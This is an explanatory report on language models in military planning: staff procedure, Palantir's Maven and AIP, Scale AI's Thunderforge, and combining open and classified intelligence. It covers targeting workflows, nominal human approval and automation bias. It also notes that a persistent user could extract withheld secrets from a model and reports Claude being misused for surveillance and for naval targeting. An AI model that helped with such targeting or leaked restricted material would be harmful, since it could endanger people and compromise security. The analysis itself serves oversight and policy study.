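# Language models as aids to military planning

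## How military staffs plan, and where a language model would fit

In military planning, a headquarters turns a task from its superiors into orders for the units under it. The commander has a staff of officers for intelligence, operations, supply and other fields, who collect the available information and work out options for the commander to choose from. Since 2023, armed forces have experimented with using large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help with this work. Some now connect these models to stored intelligence, maps and simulations.

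Whether it makes sense to use a language model in planning depends largely on how a staff spends its time. Much of the work is reading and arithmetic, which software might plausibly take over. The staff also has to decide what the operation is for, and it is harder to justify using software for that.

### Seven steps and one bridge

The US Army calls its planning procedure the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, divides it into seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis (the wargame), comparison, approval and orders. The Army has since revised the manuals the handbook was based on but kept the seven steps.

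In an invented example, a flood has cut off a town of 8,000 people, and aid trucks can reach it only over one bridge. An armed group of perhaps a hundred fighters with a few mortars holds the hills to the north. A brigade orders one of its battalions, which has nine platoons of about thirty soldiers each, to keep the bridge open.

When a battalion receives a mission, the executive officer, who runs the staff, alerts everyone, gathers the brigade's order, the maps and the existing intelligence reports, and divides up the hours left for planning. The commander gives initial guidance. The companies get a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, so they can start preparing before a plan exists.

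Mission analysis has eighteen sub-steps in the handbook, and most of them amount to careful reading. The staff searches the brigade's order for stated tasks, such as opening the bridge, and implied ones, such as keeping order when food arrives in a hungry town. It also looks for constraints, which are requirements from higher headquarters that dictate an action, such as leaving one lane free for civilians. It studies the enemy, the ground, the weather and the population, and it separates facts from assumptions. The staff can treat the bridge's ability to carry a loaded truck as a fact once an engineer has checked it. If it assumes that the armed group will leave aid workers alone, it may have to send a scout or a drone to test that.

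This produces a mission statement, which covers who, what, when, where and why, and seldom how. For example, the battalion secures the bridge by 0600 on Thursday so that aid can reach the town. The commander adds the commander's intent. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines it as a clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose and the desired end state, one that lets subordinates pursue the result without further orders when events depart from the plan. The end state is the set of conditions that should hold when the operation is over, which here might be trucks crossing daily and no mortar within range of the road. If the bridge collapses on Wednesday night, a lieutenant who knows the intent can look for a ford, while one who has only the task may keep guarding the collapsed bridge.

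A course of action is one option for carrying out the mission that sets out who does what, where, when and with what. The battalion's staff sketches three. The battalion could pack its platoons tightly around the bridge, put outposts on the ridge from which the mortars would fire, or have engineers open a second crossing downstream. Each option must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in its balance of cost and risk against gain, suitable to the commander's intent, distinguishable from the other options, and complete. Under the Department of Defense's wider test of acceptability, joint plans must also be proportional, consistent with the law of war and politically supportable. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns staffs against the common trick of writing one good option and surrounding it with throwaways.

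Force positioning, which the Army calls arraying forces, happens inside this step. Planners normally place ground units two levels down, so a battalion staff places platoons. They use generic counters at first, starting with whatever decides the operation, here the bridge, and then covering everything else. For counterinsurgency and other work among civilians, a rule of thumb is 20 to 25 security personnel per 1,000 residents, including local police. The town would need 160 to 200. If it has 40 police officers, the battalion must supply 120 to 160 soldiers, or four to six of its nine platoons, leaving three to five for the bridge and the hills. If the counters outnumber the real units, the staff considers whether better training or morale can make up the difference and, if not, whether the option is feasible. The staff may also question the rule, since a flooded town whose residents want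 the food could need far fewer guards.

The staff then wargames each option in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, while the executive officer acts as an unbiased controller. When the staff plays the tight guard, trucks start across and mortar rounds land on the approach road. The reserve platoon needs forty minutes to reach the hills, which exposes a weakness in the option. Against the ridge outposts, the intelligence officer sends fighters around the flank to mine the road. The staff drops the second crossing because the supply officer finds that the gravel cannot arrive before Friday.

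Two options remain, and the staff compares them, often with a decision matrix, against criteria that it chose during mission analysis. Choosing them early removes one source of bias, because nobody can yet see which plan a criterion will favour. The executive officer usually proposes the weights, and the commander adjusts them. With invented scores from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), the matrix could look like this:

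| Criterion | Tight guard | Ridge outposts |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 3 | 1 |
| Protection of the convoy | 1 | 3 |
| Safety of civilians | 3 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 7 | 6 |
| Total with convoy protection counted twice | 8 | 9 |

Changing one weight reverses the recommendation. That weight expresses what the commander cares about, so no amount of intelligence about the hills could have provided it.

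The commander then approves an option, alters one or rejects them all. The staff wargames an altered plan again. The commander also states how much risk is tolerable, and must ask the higher commander before accepting any risk that could wreck the larger mission. Finally, the staff writes the order, which gives every company its task and the reason for it.

The whole process is slow, and staffs often do it badly. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units short of time tend to skip steps, and that this often harms the mission. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023), an Army page that introduces a newer handbook, reports that commanders and staffs do better at the training centres when they have practised the process beforehand. Staffs would therefore want a tool that saved them hours on the reading.

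### What the software does

Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, point out that large language models are trained to predict the next word from the words before it, while armed forces want the abilities that seem to emerge from this training, such as summarising a report or answering a question about it. To write an answer, the model predicts one word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. This process does not check the text against the facts, so it can produce a fluent falsehood, which the field calls a hallucination, in the same way as a correct statement.

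The loop also usually chooses at random among likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers. For example, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. They repeated the conversation on another day, got a longer list and could find no reason for the change. This matters little in a chat, but it is a problem for a staff that gets two different enemy strengths from one set of reports.

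Three additions might make a bare model useful to a staff. The first is retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds the passages in a store of documents that best match the question, and the model receives them along with the question. An officer who asks what load a bridge can bear gets an answer based on the engineer's report, and can open the report to check. The search may still miss the right document or return an outdated one, and the model may misstate its contents.

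Tool use lets the model call other software. When the officer asks how long the convoy will take, the model writes a request in a fixed format containing, for example, a start point, an end point and a vehicle type. An ordinary route-planning program calculates the time, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. This is more reliable than having the model predict the time from text alone. Johansson and Riihonen judged summarising and drafting to be the natural strengths of language models, and thought the models would need to be combined with other tools for supply and route planning.

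An agent is a model that is given a goal and carries out a series of such steps without a person prompting each one. To find positions that cover every likely mortar site, an agent might retrieve the reports on the armed group, look up the mortars' range, query a terrain service for slopes within that range and out of sight of the bridge, run several layouts of platoons through a simulation, and write up the best. This is convenient, but if the agent looks up the wrong mortar in its second step, the platoons could end up on the wrong ridge even if it does every later step correctly.

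### The proposal and its advocates

Under the proposal, a single system would read both open and classified intelligence, use maps, databases and simulations, and recommend positions and plans to a commander, with reasons. It would be used in every step of the process up to approval, and it could draft the order afterwards.

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023), an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, made an early and influential case for using language models in planning. It opens with a fictional argument between a colonel, who wants to encircle the enemy as Hannibal did at Cannae, and a major, who uses a language model to check the idea against current intelligence and the fuel it would burn. She uses the model to find options the colonel has not considered, but he dismisses them. The article argues that military culture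 and bureaucracy are likelier obstacles than the technology.

The argument rests on a trial at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. A volunteer team from Scale AI, a company that works for the Pentagon, built an experimental model called Hermes for a student exercise about deterring an adversary short of war. The team gave it military doctrine, including the adversary's, along with open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, and taught the students how to question it. Students asked what a joint blockade is and how a certain country uses its diesel submarines. They also looked for openings in trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects. They used the answers to work out what the adversary might do and to refine their own courses of action. According to Jensen and Tadross, Hermes was strong on doctrine, though models of that time struggled with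 distances and counting.

Next, they wanted historical cases in the library, the ability to work with map symbols, and a "high-side twin", meaning a copy on classified networks that holds the full inventory of war plans. The last request makes sense because American planners develop most plans separately and often reconcile them only in a crisis, when two plans may turn out to count on the same ships. A system that could search all the plans might find the clash years earlier.

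The trial is weak evidence, though, that language models improve planning. The team logged the students' questions and talked to them informally, but did not report comparing groups with and without Hermes or grading the plans. Tadross managed Scale AI's defence and intelligence accounts. The paper describes the effort as a pilot that only illustrates what is possible, and says firmly that people must still catch the machine's errors. The fictional major in the opening story has live intelligence and fuel projections, whereas the students had a tool that answered questions from a well-stocked library. The trial supports only the students' tool, because the major's system was still a proposal.

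Later advocates argue more from speed and scale. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), writing from South Korea, argue in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* that faster movement and longer-ranged sensors and weapons enlarge the area a staff must watch, while armies have fewer people to watch it. They propose automated support for the whole planning phase, with a language model interpreting the higher headquarters' plan during mission analysis. The volume of material is also a burden. Caballero and Jenkins describe a hackathon at which a US Pacific Air Forces team used a model to summarise incoming mission reports, which takes several people weeks by hand.

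Neither paper shows that the resulting plans are better. Park and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature existing systems are and that public evaluations of complete systems remain limited, even though the US military has already connected Anthropic's model Claude to its Maven Smart System, an intelligence analysis platform. They also point out that a wrong forecast of the enemy's course of action spoils the manoeuvre plan built on it, which is a reason to be careful about automating that forecast. Caballero and Jenkins, who work at the US Air Force's graduate school, conclude that language models are better suited to supporting roles than to leading strategic decisions. They worry even about summaries, because a senior commander might act on one that contains invented information.

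### What earlier planning software lacked

For decades, computers have helped staffs plan. In 1991 American planners used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the movement of troops and cargo for the Gulf War. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded Deep Green, which was meant to turn a commander's sketch on a map into a plan and simulate many ways the battle might then go.

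Before programs of this sort can start calculating, somebody has to turn the order, the intelligence reports and the commander's wishes into tables or symbols. A language model accepts the order as written, along with a scout's report full of abbreviations and a question typed in plain English, and it can pass the right figures to a scheduler or a simulation. This is its main contribution, and a large one, because so much of mission analysis is prose.

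A language model's reasoning is harder to inspect than that of the older rule-based systems. Park and colleagues describe those systems as easy to interpret, because experts wrote the rules down and a reader can follow them. A language model can also give reasons for its recommendation, but it produces them by prediction, as it does all its text, and they may not describe how it reached the recommendation. A sensible design would leave the calculations to the scheduler and the simulation and use the model for the language tasks around them.

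### Advice, weapons and a five-second approval

A decision support system informs or recommends while a person decides, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. The planning system in the proposal is decision support, even when its plan includes a list of targets, because no platoon moves and no mortar fires if the battalion commander ignores the plan.

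The definition still applies, however, if the commander approves two hundred recommendations in a row, each within five seconds, because a person acts before anything happens. A timer that pressed the button after five seconds would send out the same two hundred orders. People want the definition to ensure that someone could stop a bad order, but a system can meet it without that being true.

A commander who quickly approves two hundred recommendations has not necessarily stopped judging them. After two days spent setting the intent and arguing over the weights, a commander may approve a new route for a fuel truck at a glance because the main decision has already been made. All two hundred recommendations may also have been good. An exercise could test the commander's judgment by including a few recommendations with serious faults, such as a platoon on the wrong bank of the river, and counting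 how many the commander refuses. A commander who catches them is quick and competent, while one who approves them, as people prone to automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's advice over contrary evidence) may well do, has left the system to run itself.

The consequences then depend on what the headquarters is approving. The system works as an automated dispatcher if the approvals send fuel trucks, but like an autonomous weapon if they release fire on targets it chose, even though it will probably still be labelled decision support. Giving recommendations "with reasons", as the proposal promises, is no protection in either case, because nobody can read the reasons in five seconds.

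## What the systems built so far do, and what they leave to people

The planning systems armed forces have bought so far are mostly ordinary software: maps, databases and programs that recognise objects in pictures. They also include a language model, which people use to ask questions and draft text. Large headquarters use some of these systems, while others exist mainly in contracts and press releases.

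### One demonstration, step by step

An advertisement by Palantir, an American data company, gives the clearest public view of how such a system divides work between software and people. Palantir released the video, which shows its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), on 25 April 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *New AI platform can create military battle plans using classified networks*. AIP connects language models to an organisation's own data on a private network. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises a March 2026 report in the magazine Wired on several Palantir demonstrations. One of them follows the script of the 2023 video almost exactly.

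In a scene described by AI News, an operator who watches eastern Europe first receives an alert that military equipment has gathered in a field 30 kilometres from friendly forces. This step doesn't need a language model, because image-recognition software can pick out vehicles in satellite or radar pictures and send a message when something unusual appears. Somebody must decide beforehand which area to watch and what counts as unusual.

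The operator then types a question about which enemy units are in the region. The model's main task is to answer it by proposing what kind of formation would have the detected equipment. In NDTV's account, it proposes an armoured battalion. This is a guess from patterns, and a mistake would matter because a battalion has dozens of tanks and a platoon has three or four.

The operator asks for new imagery with a resolution of a metre or better. The model turns this into a request that the drone's software can accept, and a Reaper drone photographs the area. VICE's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* reports that the operator looks at the pictures and finds a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank. This is the only point in the session where a person checks the system against new evidence, and the check is partial because a picture of one tank does not confirm that a battalion is present.

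Next, the operator asks for three courses of action "to target this enemy equipment". The model proposes using an F-16, long-range artillery, or a ground team with Javelin anti-tank missiles. It should fetch the number of Javelins the team has left from a supply database rather than generate it. The system sends the options up the chain of command, and a commander chooses.

These would probably not qualify as complete courses of action under the Army's handbook, since they amount to a choice of three weapons for hitting one tank. The operator had also decided to attack and asked only for ways to do it, so the model did not offer the options of watching the tank or leaving it alone.

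Once the commander has chosen, the operator asks for an analysis of the battlefield for a Stryker armoured vehicle and a platoon, and gets a route. Ordinary route-planning software can do this job, and the model can call such software. Finally, the operator has the system assign jammers to enemy communications targets. In the typed request, the operator calls these targets "validated", so a person has presumably approved them already. AIP records what the operator and the model did.

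The operator in this session orders the drone, interprets the picture and decides to attack. VICE understated this role when it complained that the human does little more than ask the chatbot what to do and approve the answer. But nearly everything the operator and the commander know about the field came through the same system. If it missed a second group of vehicles behind the treeline, none of the three options would account for them.

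The demonstration video shows what Palantir wanted to sell, but it is not evidence of how well the system performs. Palantir wrote the scenario and knew where the tank was, and nobody counted wrong answers. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the 2023 workflow notional and says it illustrated capabilities that Palantir planned for the future.

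### Maven Smart System

Palantir also builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 to bring AI to the military. According to CSIS, it shows intelligence from many sources on one map. The version at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision programs draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite images and drone video, and analysts review the labels. When a user picks a target, a recommendation program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

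Much of the time saved plausibly comes from no longer having to gather data and move it between machines, which a shared map makes possible without a language model. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, recalled people moving detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

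Language models have a smaller and less visible role. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists a tool for working with uploaded documents, another for building assistants, and a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, says that language models also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but that figure is hard to assess without a baseline or a count of errors.

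Maven is certainly in use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command, the top level of US operational headquarters, already used it. US forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran, and the Pentagon has decided to make it a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS later extrapolated a figure of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Neither figure separates officers who have the model draft courses of action from those who only look at the map.

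### Twenty people and two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown University study, follows the Army's 18th Airborne Corps through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which soldiers found targets, filtered out the unlawful ones, assigned the rest to units and fired at practice targets. It reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the Iraq war's cell for urgent targets, which had more than 2,000 staff.

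The comparison is too weak to establish the hundredfold saving in people that it implies. The corps was shooting at practice targets, while the cell in Iraq was fighting a war. Satellites, networks and computers had also improved over the two decades in between, and those improvements did not depend on Maven. Probasco writes about how the corps got the system built and deliberately omits its operational details, so she gives no count of targets or mistakes to support the claim that the corps matched the cell. Her evidence comes from interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise.

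The version of Maven she describes also relied on computer vision and on software that passes requests from analyst to commander to gun crew. The study is therefore decent evidence that a small team with good software can do work that once needed many people to move data, but it is not evidence about language models or about planning in the sense of deciding what an operation should do.

Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A single officer making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Twenty people working on nothing else would have 72 seconds for each, which is still little time to find out, for example, whether a truck is carrying mortar rounds or food.

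During the exercises, soldiers also noticed that a recognition program was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. No contract lists this job, and the soldiers could do it because the developers were at hand and updated the system every 90 days. A headquarters that receives the finished product may have nobody who would notice such a decline.

### Donovan and Thunderforge

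Scale AI, the company whose volunteers built Hermes for the Marine students, sells a product called Donovan. Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network* reported its launch in May 2023 with the same 18th Airborne Corps. Thompson (2026), in *Integrated AI*, recalls an early demonstration in which an operator asked for ships behaving unusually in the Taiwan Strait and then for courses of action. As in Palantir's video, the question determined the kind of answer. The task was surveillance, so the options included sending a patrol aircraft to look.

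Scale AI's Donovan is now mainly a tool for building agents. In the example on its product page, the customer instructs a model to act as an intelligence analyst and always cite its sources. The customer also chooses what the model may search, which in this example is a database of world events, Pentagon policy documents and a file on operations in the region. A second program filters the retrieved passages for relevance before the model answers from them. GovCon Wire reported a five-year, $100 million agreement that covers Donovan on Pentagon networks up to Top Secret. The agreement makes Donovan available to staffs, but it does not show how many of them use it for planning.

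Thunderforge is closer to the full proposal. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reported that the military wanted software to summarise large volumes of material, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* predicted that the language models would do less at first, extracting details from written reports and producing drafts for staff officers to review. Scale AI promised that the tools would be "always under human oversight".

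Progress since then is hard to determine. In May 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, told Defense One (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025) that the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action. He called the model "just a stepping stone". In January 2026 Scale AI's *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) still described Thunderforge's most ambitious part in the future tense, as agents that "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight. Two months later, in Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026), Stephenson described the command as trying to build agents that could track a ship's fuel, launcher and reloading all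 at once.

In autumn 2026 *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relayed a Breaking Defense item reporting that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster in independent tests, with output at least as good as that of control groups. This is the right kind of test, and the Hermes trial had no equivalent. But the digest identifies the testers only as a leading defence research organisation and does not say how many teams took part, and the item promotes a Scale AI e-book.

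Scale AI has also overstated the result. Its page offering the e-book, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises a 36 per cent cut in "strategic and operational planning time". The result covers only mission analysis, which is one of the seven steps and probably the one best suited to a language model. If mission analysis took a third of the planning time, cutting it by 36 per cent would shorten the whole by 12 per cent.

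US Space Command offers a better documented example of a staff at work, although the account does not measure how well the tools performed. In November 2025, more than 70 of the command's leaders spent four days using AI tools to help develop its campaign order for 2026. *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* (Oxford, 2026) reports that the teams received five campaign objectives and the command's guidance. They assembled the doctrine and manuals that the software would draw on, worked with three tools and verified the output. An analyst at the command described the process as "AI generated, human curated". People set the objectives, chose the sources and checked the results, which is a sensible division, but nobody reported how many errors the checking caught.

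### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

On 25 June 2026 the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, one of seven projects under the AI strategy it had published in January. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm, are building it with the European, Southern and Pacific commands (the last was called Indo-Pacific Command until 2026). The department's AI office, CDAO, says the project extends "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

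According to the release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The claim about commanders is hard to test, and the claim about targets depends on the word "autonomously". Without contradicting the release, an agent could scan ten thousand reports and discard nearly everything except four options, from which the commander would make the final selection.

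Outsiders have doubts about the agents. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text, however hard the task, and will invent an answer when a task needs more calculation than that. The argument is weaker when the agent passes the calculation to other software, although the model must still detect when to do so. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the project raised the more practical concern that many offices are now building their own agents, and said that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

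As of October 2026, Agent Network is best described as an announced project with contractors involved. The Pentagon promises testing and evaluation throughout development but has published no results.

GenAI.mil is a different kind of system, although the same office runs it and press coverage can confuse the two. It is a general chat assistant that the Pentagon introduced in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. Those versions are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and their uses include travel forms, policy papers and logistics documents. An officer could draft an unclassified training plan there, but not one that depends on a secret report on the enemy's location.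 Wide use of GenAI.mil therefore doesn't show that commanders rely on a model's advice in combat.

### NATO and other countries

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by the alliance's procurement agency, NCIA, lists intelligence fusion, targeting and planning among the system's uses and language models among its components. The purchase took six months, and the agency describes it as one of the fastest in NATO's history. Janes reported that, for technical reasons, Maven would not be officially tested alongside other systems at NATO's 2025 interoperability exercise.

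By June 2026 the programme had connected 15 other systems to Maven, and its users had built just under 50 applications on it. Full accreditation was still some weeks away, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Maven was due to be installed that spring at another headquarters, the command in Norfolk, Virginia. NATO's Maven is in use but still new, and the favourable accounts of it come from the people who run it. Some members want an alternative to an American supplier. France tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise that June, and the Dutch parliament has asked for a replacement for Palantir's products within two years.

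Polly Scully, Palantir's defence lead in Britain, told Rozouvan (2026), in *Special Report*, that a human stays in the loop but that the software can adapt to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within the law. In one example from the company, the system sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. So the customer has some choice over how much work is left to people. Ukraine has used AI to help find targets in its war with Russia, which is a narrower job than planning.

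Public evidence about China is thinner. A joint report by Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, quoted by Defense One in 2025, found that Chinese companies were developing AI for military decisions and combat simulation. Some had already sold products to the armed forces, but this does not establish that any headquarters uses them for planning. The South Korean system that Park and colleagues propose is at an even earlier stage, as a design in a research paper.

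### Who does what

The promises about human control mostly concern the last step, the strike. Indo-Pacific Command has the clearest rule. According to Stephenson, its commander insists on "human agency" in offensive weapons but allows much more latitude when his forces are already under fire. None of these programmes has a comparable rule about who sets the objective. People still set it, as at Space Command, but apparently because nobody has offered to automate it.

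In the table, "done now" means that officials or researchers describe people using the function, whether or not anyone has measured how well it works.

| Function | Done now | Claimed or planned | Explicitly reserved to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding equipment in images | Maven marks possible targets | Agent Network scans intelligence continuously | Reviewing the labels |
| Answering questions from documents | Maven's language tools search and summarise files | Donovan turns weeks of work into minutes | No specific rule |
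| Matching weapons to a target | Maven ranks what is available | Agent Network offers options within seconds | "Every decision", according to the Pentagon |
| Assessing courses of action | Indo-Pacific Command uses a language model to help | Thunderforge runs thousands of simulations overnight | "Human oversight", not defined further |
| Drafting plans and orders | Space Command has used AI tools on a campaign order | Thunderforge speeds up mission analysis by 36 per cent | Verifying the output, at Space Command |
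| Releasing a weapon | Users order strikes through Maven | Palantir links an approved target directly to the weapon | Offensive weapons at Indo-Pacific Command, with more latitude in defence |
| Stating the objective | People do it | No programme claims it | No specific rule |

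## Bringing open-source and classified intelligence into one system

The battalion guarding the bridge has four kinds of information about the hills to the north. A satellite photographed them on Monday, and a listening post picked up the armed group's radios on Tuesday. A shepherd talked to a patrol, and residents of the town post pictures of smoke and craters online. None of this establishes where the mortars are. The photograph shows tracks leading into some trees but not what made them. The radio signal gives only a rough direction. The shepherd says he saw tubes on a truck, but he may have a grudge against its owner, and anyone could have posted the pictures.

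These sources are worth joining because they have different gaps. If the radio bearing crosses the tracks near the clearing the shepherd described, the staff can send a drone to that clearing instead of searching the whole range of hills. Intelligence officers combined sources this way on paper maps long before computers. A language model can help with the text, such as the shepherd's story, the translated radio chatter and several thousand posts.

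Language models can analyze open-source material faster than a person can read it. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical file held about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's strongest models, finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. A program wrote the posts, and Anthropic concedes that they sound artificial, so the test is better evidence of speed than of accuracy on real files.

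### From a patrol's notes to an answer

The first step is ingestion. Software takes in the patrol's report, turns scans and recordings into text, translates if necessary and attaches a label with the sender, the secrecy level and the date. It should attach two dates, because the shepherd saw the truck on Sunday and the patrol filed its report on Tuesday. This label starts the report's provenance, the record of where the information came from and how it changed on the way.

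The system then has to identify which reports are about the same thing. One report mentions "the northern group", another names its leader, and three reports spell the nearest village differently. Software compares names, coordinates and dates, and a language model can suggest matches that a simple comparison would miss. The staff plans against too few weapons if the system wrongly counts two mortars as one, and may send a platoon after a weapon that doesn't exist if it counts the same mortar twice.

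Shared names are an obvious source of error. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to identify where photographs were taken. One showed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both fixed on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5 answered Wellington, while Opus 5 settled on Melbourne, Australia. Mythos 5 got it right. An officer can catch this kind of mistake by opening the list of reports behind an object on the map and looking for contradictions, such as a truck reported in two places at once. The system must keep the original reports so that officers can make this check and analysts can undo a bad match.

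After matching, the system stores the mortar as a structured object, a record with fields for its type, its position, when somebody last saw it and which reports mention it. Maps and simulations can use such a record directly. A staff college has tried giving a model structured reference documents in a wargame. But unless the record also has a field for how sure the observer was, "tubes that might have been mortars" easily becomes "type: mortar".

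When an officer asks about the hills, the model summarises whatever the search retrieves, ideally with a link from each sentence to its source. If the search misses the shepherd's report, the summary will read just as smoothly without it. The officer can partly guard against this by asking which kinds of source the system searched and what dates they cover. An answer about mortars that draws on no report after Sunday is worth following up.

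### Keeping secrets in a system that searches everything

Governments classify information by how much damage its release would do. The United States uses three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), and even people cleared for a level are supposed to see only what their jobs require. The armed group already knows where its mortars are, but the radio intercept is kept secret because the group would change its radios if it learned that somebody was listening.

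For this reason, secret material sits on separate networks. Caballero and Jenkins describe this separation at the CIA in 2024. Thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies used a tool called Osiris to summarise open sources with annotations, while a Microsoft model handled sensitive data in a cloud cut off from outside networks. Under this arrangement, an analyst still has to combine the open-source and classified information.

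A combined system normally runs on the classified network and imports copies of public material. Importing is fairly safe if somebody screens the material for malicious software, but anything sent back out could leak secrets, including a search query. If planners ask a commercial map service about parking for forty trucks beside a bridge, the company learns that a convoy is coming.

Within the secret network, an answer has to obey the access rules of every document it draws on. The safest method is for the search program to check who is asking and pass the model only what that person may see. Giving the model everything and instructing it not to reveal the intercept is much weaker, because the intercept still influences its output and a persistent user may get the model to repeat it. The answer should also carry the strictest label among its sources, and keep it when somebody saves the answer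 as a new document. Training a model on secret reports is riskier still, because there is no dependable way to remove one report's influence for a reader who isn't allowed to see it.

Because of filtering, an allied officer in the same headquarters could ask the same question and get a map without the mortars. If the system added a note that it had withheld two reports, the officer would know the map was incomplete, but would also learn that the reports exist. Somebody has to decide in advance, for each partner, whether the system should show such a note.

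The people who run the software can also weaken or remove these rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. One component writes a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant removed its warrant requirement. The platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could close the consultant's account but could not shut the platform down.

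A reader can sometimes spot a leak when an answer carries a lower classification label than a source it cites. A better test is to plant a harmless document containing a made-up code word on the restricted side, then ask about it from accounts that should not have access to it. Access filters are well understood in ordinary databases, but there is little public evidence about how well they work with the models now on military networks. The job is also getting bigger, because the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight on 1 May 2026 (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

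### When harmless facts add up

Filters check documents one at a time, so they can miss facts that are sensitive only in combination. For example, a fuel delivery on Wednesday, a road closure on Thursday morning and a bakery's order for 8,000 loaves are each harmless information, but together they reveal when an aid convoy will leave. American rules let officials classify a combination of facts that are individually unclassified. Caballero and Jenkins reported that a Pentagon task force was studying how language models affect such rules. A model that combines facts on request can produce a secret from documents that all passed the filter, so somebody has to check the answer as well as its sources.

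Anthropic measured something similar by giving models a week of old, anonymised Twitter messages from each of 1,697 real users and asking where each user lived. For 135 of them, or 8 per cent, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had named a student hall, a venue or a street, but 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic attributed another 23 to luck. For the typical user, even the best model was about 20 kilometres off. The method therefore seriously exposes only a few people, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

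Any side in a conflict can use the same method. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a user linked to Iran had used Claude to collect public information and develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. The user combined captions from published military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, queries for commercial satellite images and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. Anthropic closed the account, built ways to detect similar use and informed the authorities. It did not report that the user had found a particular ship or that anyone had used the material in an attack.

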